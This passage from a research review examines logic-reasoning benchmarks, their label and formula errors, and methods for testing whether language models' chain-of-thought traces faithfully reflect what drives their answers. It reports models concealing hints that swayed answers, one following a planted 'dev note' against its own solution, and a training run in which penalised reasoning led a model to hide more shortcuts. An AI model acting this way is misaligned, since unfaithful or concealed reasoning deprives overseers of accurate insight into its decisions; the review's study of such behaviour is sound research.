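| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained | Versions that improved (of 64) |
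|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 53.7 | 52.0–63.1 | 78.3 | 66.5–84.2 | 41 |
| Detective puzzles | 28.8 | 18.2–29.5 | 40.1 | 27.2–47.8 | 13 |
| WinoWhy | 48.6 | 20.9–63.2 | 71.0 | 19.8–79.3 | 18 |
| Average of all five tests | 55.4 | 48.9–59.2 | 68.4 | 55.3–71.0 | 30 |

Cao and colleagues report gains of up to 14.6 points. One version of Llama achieved that gain on WinoWhy, but fewer than half of the 64 versions had a higher average than the untrained model. Transfer to FOLIO was more common but depended on the student model, with 30 of the 32 Llama versions improving, compared with 11 of the 32 Qwen versions. On the detective puzzles, training made 31 of the 32 Llama versions worse.

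Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction puzzles transfer best. However, training Llama on Qwen's deduction solutions lowered its average under all four methods. Llama scored best on FOLIO after training on abduction puzzles, and Qwen did so after training on number sequences. Neither result looks like a direct transfer of deduction. The solutions may instead have taught the models to write out answers more carefully, but the tests scored only final answers, so they can't show whether this happened.

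One FOLIO problem that Cao and colleagues present as a success shows why the reasoning needs checking. The premises state that Barutin Cove is on Snow Island, that Snow Island is in the South Shetland Islands, and that Antarctica "is located on the South Shetland Islands". The conclusion to be judged is that Barutin Cove is not in Antarctica. A Qwen model trained on deduction answered "false" and was marked correct. But the premises only place the cove and Antarctica in the same islands, so the strict answer is "unknown". The model reached "false" by reversing the last premise, as if the islands were in Antarctica. The answer key appears to contain the same mistake.

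### Errors in FOLIO's formulas and labels

Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues had used a logic program to check whether the formulas had valid syntax and produced the right labels. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) still found errors when they checked the validation set by hand. They counted each of the set's 73 stories and 202 conclusions as one item.

| Problem | Items affected | Share |
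|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 117 | 42.5% of all items |
| Ambiguous sentence | 49 | 17.8% of all items |
| Wrong label | 17 | 8.4% of conclusions |

A story has about six sentences, and one wrong sentence makes the whole story wrong. If each faulty item contained one faulty sentence, about 18% of the sentences would be wrong. Two reviewers checked each other's work and initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct on 9.1% of the items, so another pair might arrive at somewhat different totals.

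Some misspellings can break a proof. In a story about a student club, inactive members chaperone high school dances, and people who chaperone the dances are not students at the school. Everyone in the club either performs in talent shows or is inactive. It follows that if Bonnie, a club member, is a student at the school, she performs in talent shows. But one formula has "highSchoolDance" and another has "highSchoolDances". A solver treats these as two unrelated things, so it would reject this valid inference.

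An error can also make an invalid step look valid. MALLS, the other dataset in the audit, contains sentences and formulas written by GPT-4. One sentence states that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. The formula reverses the implication, so every relaxing vacation has both. The table shows how this would affect two steps about one vacation.

| Step | Follows from the sentence | Result with the wrong formula | Result with the corrected formula |
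|---|---|---|---|
| It is relaxing, so it has beautiful scenery. | no | passes | fails |
| It has beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, so it is relaxing. | yes | fails | passes |

Brunello and colleagues measured how much such errors affect scores by asking three models to translate the FOLIO sentences into logic. When the translations were scored against the corrected formulas, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 74.2% for Gemma 4 31B, from 47.5% to 58.5% for Qwen3-30B, and from 48.4% to 61.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The models also received a corrected list of names and properties to use, which may explain part of the increase. These scores measure translation, so they don't show how much a model's accuracy on the true, false and unknown labels would change.

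The wrong labels matter when the difference between models is small. Cao and colleagues' FOLIO scores are consistent with a test of 203 questions, the size of the original validation set. On a test of that size, their best Qwen version gave about 12 more correct answers than the untrained model. Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 labels in this set, enough to noticeably increase or reduce a gain of this size.

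### Do the human proofs follow from what they cite?

*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (October 2026) applies a similar check to P-FOLIO. Of the 868 human proofs for true or false conclusions, it excluded 105 because a program could not read the problem's formulas, 354 because the premises' formulas didn't imply the label, and 23 because the formulas needed a parenthesis added or removed. The results therefore cover only the remaining 386 proofs, whose problems had the cleanest formulas.

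The 354 mismatches are 46% of the readable problems, while Brunello and colleagues' solver results differed from FOLIO's labels only 18% of the time. Part of the difference may come from conclusions labelled "unknown", which only Brunello and colleagues included. A broken formula often proves nothing, so the result can match the label "unknown" even though the formula is wrong.

P-FOLIO has no formulas for its proof steps, so OpenAI's o3-mini translated the steps into formulas. It was instructed to use only the names already in the problem and to preserve any mistakes. The solver Z3 then looked for a situation in which the statements cited in support of a step were true and its conclusion was false. The step passed if none existed.

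For the first step about LG34, Z3 received these formulas:

- LabMonitor(lg-34)
- ∀x (LabMonitor(x) → Discounted(x))
- ¬Discounted(lg-34)

They can't all be true, so the step follows from its citations. If the annotator had cited only premise 2, the step would have failed, because premise 2 doesn't establish that LG34 was a lab monitor.

For each failed step, the researchers repeated the test with all of the problem's premises. This separated steps with incomplete citations from steps that didn't follow from the problem at all. The 1,514 steps fell into five groups:

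| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Follows from the cited support | 1,075 |
| Follows from the full set of premises but not from the cited support | 191 |
| Does not follow even from the full set of premises | 39 |
| No usable translation | 143 |
| Not tested, usually because it cites a missing step | 66 |

Z3 tested 1,305 steps, and 230 of them (17.6%) failed the first test. Only 202 of the 386 proofs (52.3%) passed every check. Most failures came from poor citation of premises, since 191 of the 230 failed steps passed when Z3 had all the premises.

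The worked example in *P-FOLIO*, about a haunted house, has citation errors. One step cites a step that doesn't exist. Two others have swapped citations, so each cites the earlier step that the other needs. The final conclusion is still correct.

The researchers then examined the remaining 39 steps by hand, comparing the English sentences with the formulas. They found three causes:

- **Human reasoning errors (21 steps).** One premise denies that a Harry Styles song is both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that it was neither. But denying that two things are both true doesn't make each of them false.
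- **Translation errors by o3-mini (11 steps).** A premise states that Wildfeed exists as an unannounced program, and the annotator concluded that Wildfeed is a program. FOLIO's formula treats "Wildfeed" as a property, but o3-mini used it as the name of an individual thing. Z3 therefore couldn't connect the two.
- **Errors in FOLIO's formulas (7 steps).** A premise calls Bob a businessman, but its formula records only that he is a business person. The annotator's correct conclusion that he is a businessman therefore failed.

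Only 1.6% of the tested steps have confirmed reasoning errors. Counting all 230 initial failures as reasoning errors would have overstated the annotators' error rate about elevenfold. A model whose proof differs from the human one could easily be right, especially if they differ on which premises a step needs.

Passing steps can also have bad translations. In a random sample of 50 passing steps, 46 translations were faithful. Three produced a formula stronger than the original sentence. This is usually harmless for the step itself, because anything that proves the stronger claim also proves the weaker one, but it can give unwarranted support to a later step that relies on the formula. The other translation represented a property as a named thing, which could have let an invalid step pass.

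### VeriCoT: adding the premises that a trace leaves out

Model-written traces seldom cite all their support. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a checker that looks for the missing premises. It handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If repeated attempts fail, the step is untranslatable.
2. A solver tests whether the formula contradicts what the checker has already established. If so, the step is a contradiction.
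3. The solver tests whether the formula follows from what the checker has established. If so, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, a language model suggests supporting premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The solver discards any that conflict with the established formulas.
5. If the step follows once the remaining premises are added, it passes. If not, it is ungrounded.

A whole trace passes only if every step does.

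In Feng and colleagues' example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step of the trace is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", which becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. The established facts include his year of birth but nothing about ages, so the step neither contradicts them nor follows from them. The language model then generates the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. With this premise, the step follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18.

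Feng and colleagues write that "Charlie is at most 15" would be inconsistent with this premise. But the premise sets only an upper limit of 18, which doesn't rule out a lower age, so the step would be ungrounded by the method's own rules. To find a contradiction, the checker would also need a lower limit, such as that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

Adding common-sense premises is reasonable for questions about benefits, but on rule problems it could let VeriCoT pass a step that doesn't follow from the theory, as long as the added premise doesn't contradict anything.

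Feng and colleagues tested the method on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also VeriCoT's language model. The table gives their results in percent, except for the accuracy of failed traces, which can be calculated from the other figures.

| Dataset | Traces that passed | Answer accuracy, passed traces | Answer accuracy, failed traces | Answer accuracy, all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 | 75.8 |
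| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 | 81.4 |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 | 80.0 |

Passing was a useful sign that the answer was correct on ProofWriter, but it made little difference on the biomedical questions. The method also rejected most traces with correct answers, including 44% of those on ProofWriter. Some may have contained bad steps, while others may have failed because of translation errors or a premise the checker didn't find. Feng and colleagues compared VeriCoT's verdicts with final answers but not with human judgements of each step, so the results don't show how often it was wrong about validity.

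Most of the traces that passed needed the premise search, and without it only 3.3% of the ProofWriter traces passed. When Claude revised its failed traces using the checker's error reports, the share that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but answer accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%.

The verdicts were more useful for choosing training data. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's ProofWriter traces. The model scored 51.1% when trained only on traces that had passed and 47.3% when trained on traces chosen at random. They attribute the difference to the higher share of correct answers among the traces that passed.

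## Changing the trace or the prompt to see what the answer depends on

A correct proof that Bob is green passes every step check, even if the model's answer was already fixed as "true" before it wrote the proof. Researchers test whether the answer depends on the proof by changing something and asking again. RuleTaker's sentence-removal test changed the theory. Other tests change the trace, or add a cue to the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it.

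Most of these experiments use exam questions or mathematics. Four of the datasets test logic: LogiQA (questions from a Chinese civil service exam), PrOntoQA, a set of ordering puzzles, and UniADILR.

### Four changes to the trace about Bob

Suppose a model writes "Bob is big, so he is rough. He is rough, so he is green" and answers "true". An experimenter can alter this trace in four ways and ask the model for its answer again.

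| Test | What replaces the trace | Expected result if the answer depends on the written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | "Bob is big, so he is rough", or nothing at all | the answer often changes, especially when nothing is left |
| False step | "Bob is big, but he is not rough", after which the model continues | the answer changes to "false" |
| Paraphrase | "Since Bob is big, he must be rough, and that makes him green" | the answer stays the same |
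| Filler | a row of dots as long as the trace | accuracy falls to its level without a trace |

Truncating the trace or adding false steps tests whether the model had already settled on its answer. The paraphrase test checks for information hidden in the choice of words, which rewording would remove. The filler test checks whether a trace helps only because longer text gives the network more computation, in which case dots should help too.

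Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran all four tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences each. For the truncation test, they cut each trace after every sentence and recorded how often the model still gave its original answer. They plotted this rate against the share of the trace that remained and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means cutting the trace never changed the answer, and a larger area means the answer depended more on the trace. They scored the false-step test the same way. The table shows four of the eight sets.

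| Questions | Area, truncation | Area, false step | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On LogiQA, the trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it made correct answers wrong almost as often as it fixed wrong ones. An answer can therefore depend on a trace that contains poor reasoning. On ARC Easy, the model answered nearly all the questions correctly without the trace, and adding it made little difference.

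Filler did not raise accuracy on any of the eight sets, and paraphrasing barely changed it, so for this model the benefit came from the content of the traces. The false-step scores may be slightly too low, because another model wrote the mistakes and Lanham and colleagues guarantee only that at least 80% of the mistakes were plausible.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, writing a trace changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. They describe this as less faithful reasoning in larger models, but it could also mean that larger models can answer more questions without writing anything. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the model has settled on its answer can still be faithful.

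The same ambiguity affects a test of newer models. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) removed the whole trace on 100 grade-school mathematics problems and asked for the answer alone. The answer changed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures show how often a model needs to write out its work, though Mehta treats them as faithfulness scores.

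Another of Mehta's results casts doubt on the measurement. Claude's score rose from 27% with one sampled trace per problem to 89% with five. All the traces came from the same prompt and settings, so sampling more should have left the average roughly unchanged.

### False steps in PrOntoQA traces

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step in correct traces for PrOntoQA logic problems, for example by changing "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". They then deleted everything after that step and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct answer changed.

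Their measure of confidence is the margin between the network's score for the correct answer and its score for the best alternative. The result is the percentage of this margin that the corruption removes:

100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the result is −50, meaning the model became more confident after the corruption.

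Confidence fell for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. One scored 20.6 and the other 84.3, but the two scores are swapped between the paper's text and its results table. Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of the problems correctly but scored −52.5. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning was an after-the-fact rationalisation.

If Gemma had ignored the trace, its confidence would have stayed about the same and the score would have been near zero rather than negative. The corrupted traces were also shorter than the originals, which alone may have raised Gemma's confidence. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the later steps mixes two effects, and they suggest replacing a single step and keeping the rest.

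They also report a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption does the most damage, and state that later steps contribute little or nothing. Across their tasks, they place it 70–85% of the way through the trace. On PrOntoQA, however, it was the last of 16 steps for both Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, so there were no later steps to discard.

### When a model can work out the answer again

The main objection to false-step tests is that a good reasoner should reject a false step. Suppose an experimenter inserts "Bob is not rough" into the trace. The theory is still in the prompt, so a capable model can reread Rule 1, work out that Bob is rough, and answer "true". The test would then suggest that the model doesn't use its trace, even though the original trace may have produced the original answer.

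*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) changes one step in a model's own correct trace, lets the model continue, and counts a correct final answer as a sign of robustness. A false-step test is almost the same experiment, but it would count that answer as evidence of unfaithfulness.

One reply is to read what the model writes after the false step. If it writes "Wait, Rule 1 makes big people rough", the new trace explains the answer. If it writes "so he is green" without comment, the correction must have come from outside the text. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark built on altered reasoning, therefore checks separately whether the trace and the answer support the same position and whether the alteration has any effect. Most of the failures it found were inconsistencies. With the gpt-oss models, the alteration often changed the position in the reasoning but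 not the final answer.

Even a silent correction doesn't prove that the answer didn't depend on the trace. Barez and colleagues point out that a wrong step can still help the model reach its conclusion, as the miscalculated side of the triangle in their example may have done.

Another reply is to delete steps instead of falsifying them, which avoids adding text that the model would never have written. *LIFT* (2025) gives the formula for scoring such a cut at step *i*:

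log *p*(answer | question, full trace) − log *p*(answer | question, steps before *i*).

If the probability of "true" is 0.98 with the full trace and 0.49 when the trace stops before the second step, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. But deleting steps does not fully answer the objection, because a model can also fill in missing steps internally, and Bob's proof has only two steps.

A model's answer is more likely to depend on its trace when the problem is hard. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the trace to examine whether they constrain what the model writes next, and argues that the trace's causal role depends on task difficulty. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this view, since dependence was greatest on AQuA, where the model was right only 28% of the time without a trace. Some rule problems are also hard enough for the trace to matter. On Vompa and Tammet's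 problems, Qwen 3 did well only when it could write out its steps, so writing must have contributed to its answers, although this doesn't show that each written step was accurate.

A changed answer is therefore more informative than an unchanged one in a false-step test. If the answer changes, it probably depended on the altered text, provided a harmless paraphrase doesn't also change it. This control matters because *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* found that changes of style alone could prevent recovery. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used its trace, or it may have corrected the false step.

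### Adding a hint to the prompt

A hint test changes the prompt and leaves the trace alone. An experimenter asks whether Bob is green, and the model answers "true". The experimenter asks again, adding "I think the answer is false". If the model now answers "false", the hint probably caused the change. A complete trace should mention the hint. An unfaithful trace might leave it out and give a different reason, such as that no rule applies to Bob.

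Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) describes their tests of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with two main kinds of cue. They either rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A), or added a suggested answer. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their plausible explanations did not reveal its influence.

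Anthropic later tested two reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The paper cautions that the questions did not require written reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) is a larger study of 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. It uses 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, and none of its datasets is specifically a logic test. Young asked each model every question once without a hint and six times with different hints that all pointed to the same wrong answer, which gave 41,832 responses.

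Young counted a hint as influential only if the model changed its answer to the suggested one. The five hints that added text changed the answer in this way 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs that used them. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The last column of the table gives the results of a second method, which searched for keywords and, if it found none, used a vote of three other models.

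| Source of the suggested answer | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Claude as judge (%) | Acknowledged, second method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grading system | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
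| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to option (A). It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of this comparison.

The ranking of hints can change with the judge. The professor hint had the second-lowest rate when Claude judged the traces but the highest under the keyword method. If a trace mentions the professor's opinion but presents the same answer as reached independently, it contains the keyword, but a stricter judge may not count it as acknowledging reliance on the hint.

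Acknowledgement rates also varied between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters active at a time explained little of this variation (*R*² = 0.07). DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% Anthropic found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judge and possible updates to the model explain the gap. A third study, *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a rate of 59% with the professor cue on general-knowledge questions. Figures from different studies are hard to compare because acknowledgement rates depend on the hints and the judge.

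Young also searched the traces and the final answers shown to users for hint-related keywords. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. Young sees this gap as suppression, but it may also be brevity, because a final answer usually leaves out most of the reasoning.

### DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles

Young counted only the cases where a hint changed the answer. Cornish and Rogers looked at every response, which led them to a different conclusion about DeepSeek-R1. Their study is also the most detailed of these hint studies on logic problems.

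Each of Cornish and Rogers's puzzles describes the order of four or five objects and asks about one position. In one, five birds sit on a branch. The hawk is third from the left, the crow is left of the hawk, the quail is left of the crow, and the owl is left of the robin, so the quail is leftmost. Cornish and Rogers took 281 puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a public benchmark, and wrote the other 164 themselves. They ran the model on their own hardware so that no provider could add hidden instructions.

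They tested four conditions:

- **No hint.**
- **Subtle hint:** the correct option in all eight worked examples is (A).
- **Weak hint:** the user suggests (A) but asks for the model's opinion.
- **Strong hint:** a line marked "dev note" states that the correct answer is (A).

Option (A) was correct for 146 puzzles and wrong for 299, so the same hint was sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful. Without a hint, DeepSeek-R1 solved 444 of the 445 puzzles. In the remaining puzzle, it ordered the objects correctly but didn't choose an option.

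Cornish and Rogers recorded, as percentages, how often the model mentioned the hint in its trace and how often it rechecked the solution there, for example by writing "double-check" or trying another arrangement.

| Hint | Mentioned when (A) is right | Mentioned when (A) is wrong | Rechecked when (A) is right | Rechecked when (A) is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| Subtle | 0 | 0 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
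| Weak | 4.1 | 29.8 | 54.8 | 71.9 |
| Strong | 1.4 | 94.6 | 45.2 | 99.7 |

The strong hint changed 31 correct answers to (A), and the model mentioned the hint in 30 of those traces. A study that counted only changed answers would have found DeepSeek-R1 97% faithful. One of these traces clearly shows the cause of the wrong answer. The model worked out that the correct option was (B), noted that this conflicted with the developer's note, and answered (A) anyway.

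When the strong hint was correct, the model mentioned it in only two of 146 traces. The hint may have played no part, since the model solved these puzzles without help. Cornish and Rogers reply that the model still had to choose to ignore the hint, and that a faithful trace would report this choice. This standard seems too strict, because a trace can be faithful without listing everything in the prompt that had no effect.

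The change in rechecking is better evidence. With a correct strong hint, the share of traces in which the model rechecked the solution fell from 62.3% to 45.2%, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The hint therefore affected what the model wrote, though the model almost never mentioned it. The changes under the subtle and weak hints were not significant after the same correction.

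Less rechecking doesn't prove that the hint helped determine the answer. The model was already close to 100% accuracy, so a correct hint could change very few answers. A wrong hint creates a conflict that the model has to resolve, which could explain both the extra checks and the frequent mentions. Cornish and Rogers conclude that the traces are better understood as after-the-fact rationalisations. Their results show that the traces leave out something that influenced the checking, but they don't show that the written deductions played no part in the answers.

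*Unspoken Hints* tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2-Flash on three mathematics datasets and UniADILR, a logical reasoning dataset. Correct hints raised accuracy substantially, especially on harder problems and on logic, but the models acknowledged the hints inconsistently.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questions how much these omissions matter. It argues that reporting every influence is a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need. It suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning. On this view, the trace for a long rule problem could be essential to the answer even if it never mentioned a hint.

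### From prompt to trace to answer

Hint tests detect only the influences that an experimenter thought to add. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) propose a more general approach that treats a response as a prompt *P*, a trace *C* and an answer *A*. In a faithful response, the information that determines the answer flows from the prompt through the trace to the answer, while in an unfaithful one, some of it bypasses the trace.

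They define three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace settles the answer. Formally, the entropy *H*(*A* | *C*), which is the uncertainty about the answer given the trace, is low.
- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

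The short proof about Bob is sufficient, but it is not necessary if the model wrote it after copying "true" from a note in the prompt. A trace can also be necessary but incomplete, for example if the model needed it to reach the answer but was also influenced by a hint that does not appear in the trace.

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the trace to a separate model and calculate the entropy of that model's prediction. If the model assigns 90% to "true" and 10% to "false", the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If it assigns 50% to each, the entropy is 1 bit, and the model cannot tell from the trace which answer is more likely.

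They measure completeness in two ways. The first blocks the network's attention from the answer back to the prompt and compares the new answer probabilities with the original ones. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)],

where *p* gives the original probabilities and *q* those after blocking. If "true" stays at 90%, the divergence is zero. If it falls to 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits, which means that the answer still depended on direct access to the prompt. For necessity, the same method blocks attention to the trace instead, and a large divergence is the desired result.

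The second way uses gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each piece of text. Completeness requires that the prompt's share of the total sensitivity should be small, and necessity requires that the trace's share should be large.

Information from the prompt can still reach the answer when attention to the prompt is blocked. The model had access to the prompt while it wrote the trace, so its internal activity at the trace's positions may carry information that the words don't express. A hint in the prompt could affect the answer this way, and the attention test would count that effect as the trace's. The entropy measure avoids this problem because the separate model receives only the trace's words.

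Jia and colleagues checked the measures on graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to a panel of four language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. The KL measure of necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order, and the KL measure of completeness became unreliable when the model was nearly certain of its answer. The check included no logic problems, and it compared only two models, so an irrelevant measure would have had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

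The framework can guide training too. Jia and colleagues changed how models learn from rewards so that training would not reinforce direct links from the prompt to the answer. On arithmetic with hints and on code repair, the traces then showed shortcuts more openly. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. In that run, the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

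### Labelling a single trace

Averages over many questions can't show whether a single trace is faithful. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore collected more than 1,000 traces for *FaithCoT-Bench* and had two experts label each one. The traces came from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions covered logic (LogiQA), algebra, biology and common misconceptions.

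The experts looked for post-hoc reasoning, which justifies an answer the model had already chosen, and spurious chains, whose steps have no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common signs of unfaithfulness were skipped steps (24.4%) and explanations that selected only the supporting evidence (19.7%).

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
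| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Almost a quarter of the correct answers came with a trace labelled unfaithful, while nearly half of the wrong answers had one labelled faithful.

These labels are limited because the experts could only read the text, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness this way. "Fae is a cat, so Fae is not herbivorous" skips a step, but it may be exactly how the model reasoned. The after-the-fact proof about Bob has no visible fault, so the experts would presumably label it faithful. Their high agreement doesn't remove this problem, and it is partly a result of discussing disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't resolve. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's actual process, and describe the labels as practical substitutes.

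They then tested 11 automatic methods against the labels. The table shows some of the results on LogiQA. Each number is an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged traces that were labelled unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method found. A perfect score is 100.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4 | 37.0 | 26.5 | 25.0 |
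| Truncation | 48.6 | 40.4 | 34.4 | 43.8 |
| False step | 47.9 | 38.3 | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Paraphrase | 47.9 | 29.8 | 42.6 | 38.3 |
| Model judges each step | 59.4 | 51.2 | 59.0 | 42.5 |
| Model judges the whole trace | 77.7 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 54.7 |

The intervention tests did only moderately better than guessing, and in one case worse. A language model that judged the whole trace came closest to the experts' labels. Shen and colleagues conclude that model judges are the best detectors. But the judge and the experts both rely on the visible text, so they could agree and both be wrong about what the tested model did. The interventions may score poorly because they detect something the labels don't capture.

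Difficulty also has different effects under the two approaches. Lanham and colleagues found that models depended less on their traces when addition problems were easier. In Shen and colleagues' study, experts labelled 18.2% of traces unfaithful on easy LogiQA questions and 38.3% on hard ones. Readers can see the gaps and contradictions that hard questions produce more often, but they may find no fault in a proof that the model didn't need to answer an easy question.

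### Judged and actual importance of steps

*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, published in September 2026, tests directly whether the text of a step reveals how much the step mattered. It measures a step's importance by stopping the trace just before and just after the step and letting the same model finish 50 times from each point. If 60% of the continuations reach the original answer from before the step and 85% from after it, the step's importance is 25 percentage points. This method avoids unnatural text because it cuts the trace without editing it.

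The main experiments tested small Qwen3 models on 180 mathematics problems. A step counted as consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. When the smallest model responded without its extended thinking mode, only about 2% of its steps were consequential.

Similar sentences could differ greatly in importance. In one geometry solution, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup had no effect. A later sentence about a possible error in the coordinates of point A raised the model's chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

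Language models asked to pick out the consequential steps did better than chance, but the best score was only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allows. Training a model for this task helped, mostly with responses that ended in a wrong answer. The trained model scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those and 0.065 to 0.10 on correct responses, on a scale where chance is about 0.02 and the noise limit is about 0.6. These results undermine the idea that a model judge can read a correct solution and identify the steps that produced the answer. The experiments did not include rule problems, where a proof at least shows which steps are logically required.

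In a second experiment using this measure, Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 moral dilemmas with and without a hint that the person describing the situation was not in the wrong. The hint reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, so it seems to have largely determined the answer before the reasoning began.

A step can be logically necessary and still have low importance, as the paper shows with the example of evaluating a Boolean expression. A strong model may reach the right answer from any point in its trace, so no step raises the chance of success, even though each one calculates a value that the solution needs. Similarly, every proof that Bob is green has to pass through "Bob is rough", but that step would have zero importance for a model that always solves the problem.

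## Systems that compute the answer from the written proof

Interventions are hard to interpret when the answer stays the same. Some researchers avoid this problem by limiting what each part of a system receives, so that the answer must come from the stated steps. ProofWriter's iterative version partly does this, because a program looks for the answer among the conclusions the model has written. Later systems also restrict the information available within a step, or use a logic solver for the deduction.

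### FaiRR: a rule, some facts and a conclusion

Sanyal and colleagues built FaiRR from three separately trained networks and a simple program. Each part receives only some of the information.

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rule selector | the query, all facts and all rules | one rule, or a signal to stop |
| Fact selector | the query, the chosen rule and all facts | one or more facts |
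| Composer | the chosen rule and facts only | a conclusion |
| Matching program | the query and all the conclusions | true, false or unknown |

For the query "Bob is green", the procedure could run as follows:

1. The rule selector picks "Big people are rough".
2. The fact selector picks "Bob is big".
3. The composer receives those two sentences and writes "Bob is rough", which joins the facts.
4. In the next round, the selectors pick "Rough people are green" and "Bob is rough", and the composer writes "Bob is green".
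5. The rule selector signals a stop. The program finds the query among the conclusions and answers "true".

As in ProofWriter, the program also looks for the query's negation, and it answers "unknown" if it finds neither. The proof is the record of what the selectors picked. Because the composer never receives the query, it can't tailor its conclusions to the query. It also can't use a sentence that the selectors left out.

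Sanyal and colleagues object that ProofWriter works in the opposite order, writing a conclusion before it cites any support. To test whether it still selects its premises first internally, they took theories on which it had made errors and deleted every irrelevant sentence, then added the deleted sentences back a few at a time. In the earlier example about Chris, adding "Steve is blue" was enough to produce a false conclusion about Dave. With two more sentences added, ProofWriter cited "Steve is blue" as its support but still concluded that Dave is quiet.

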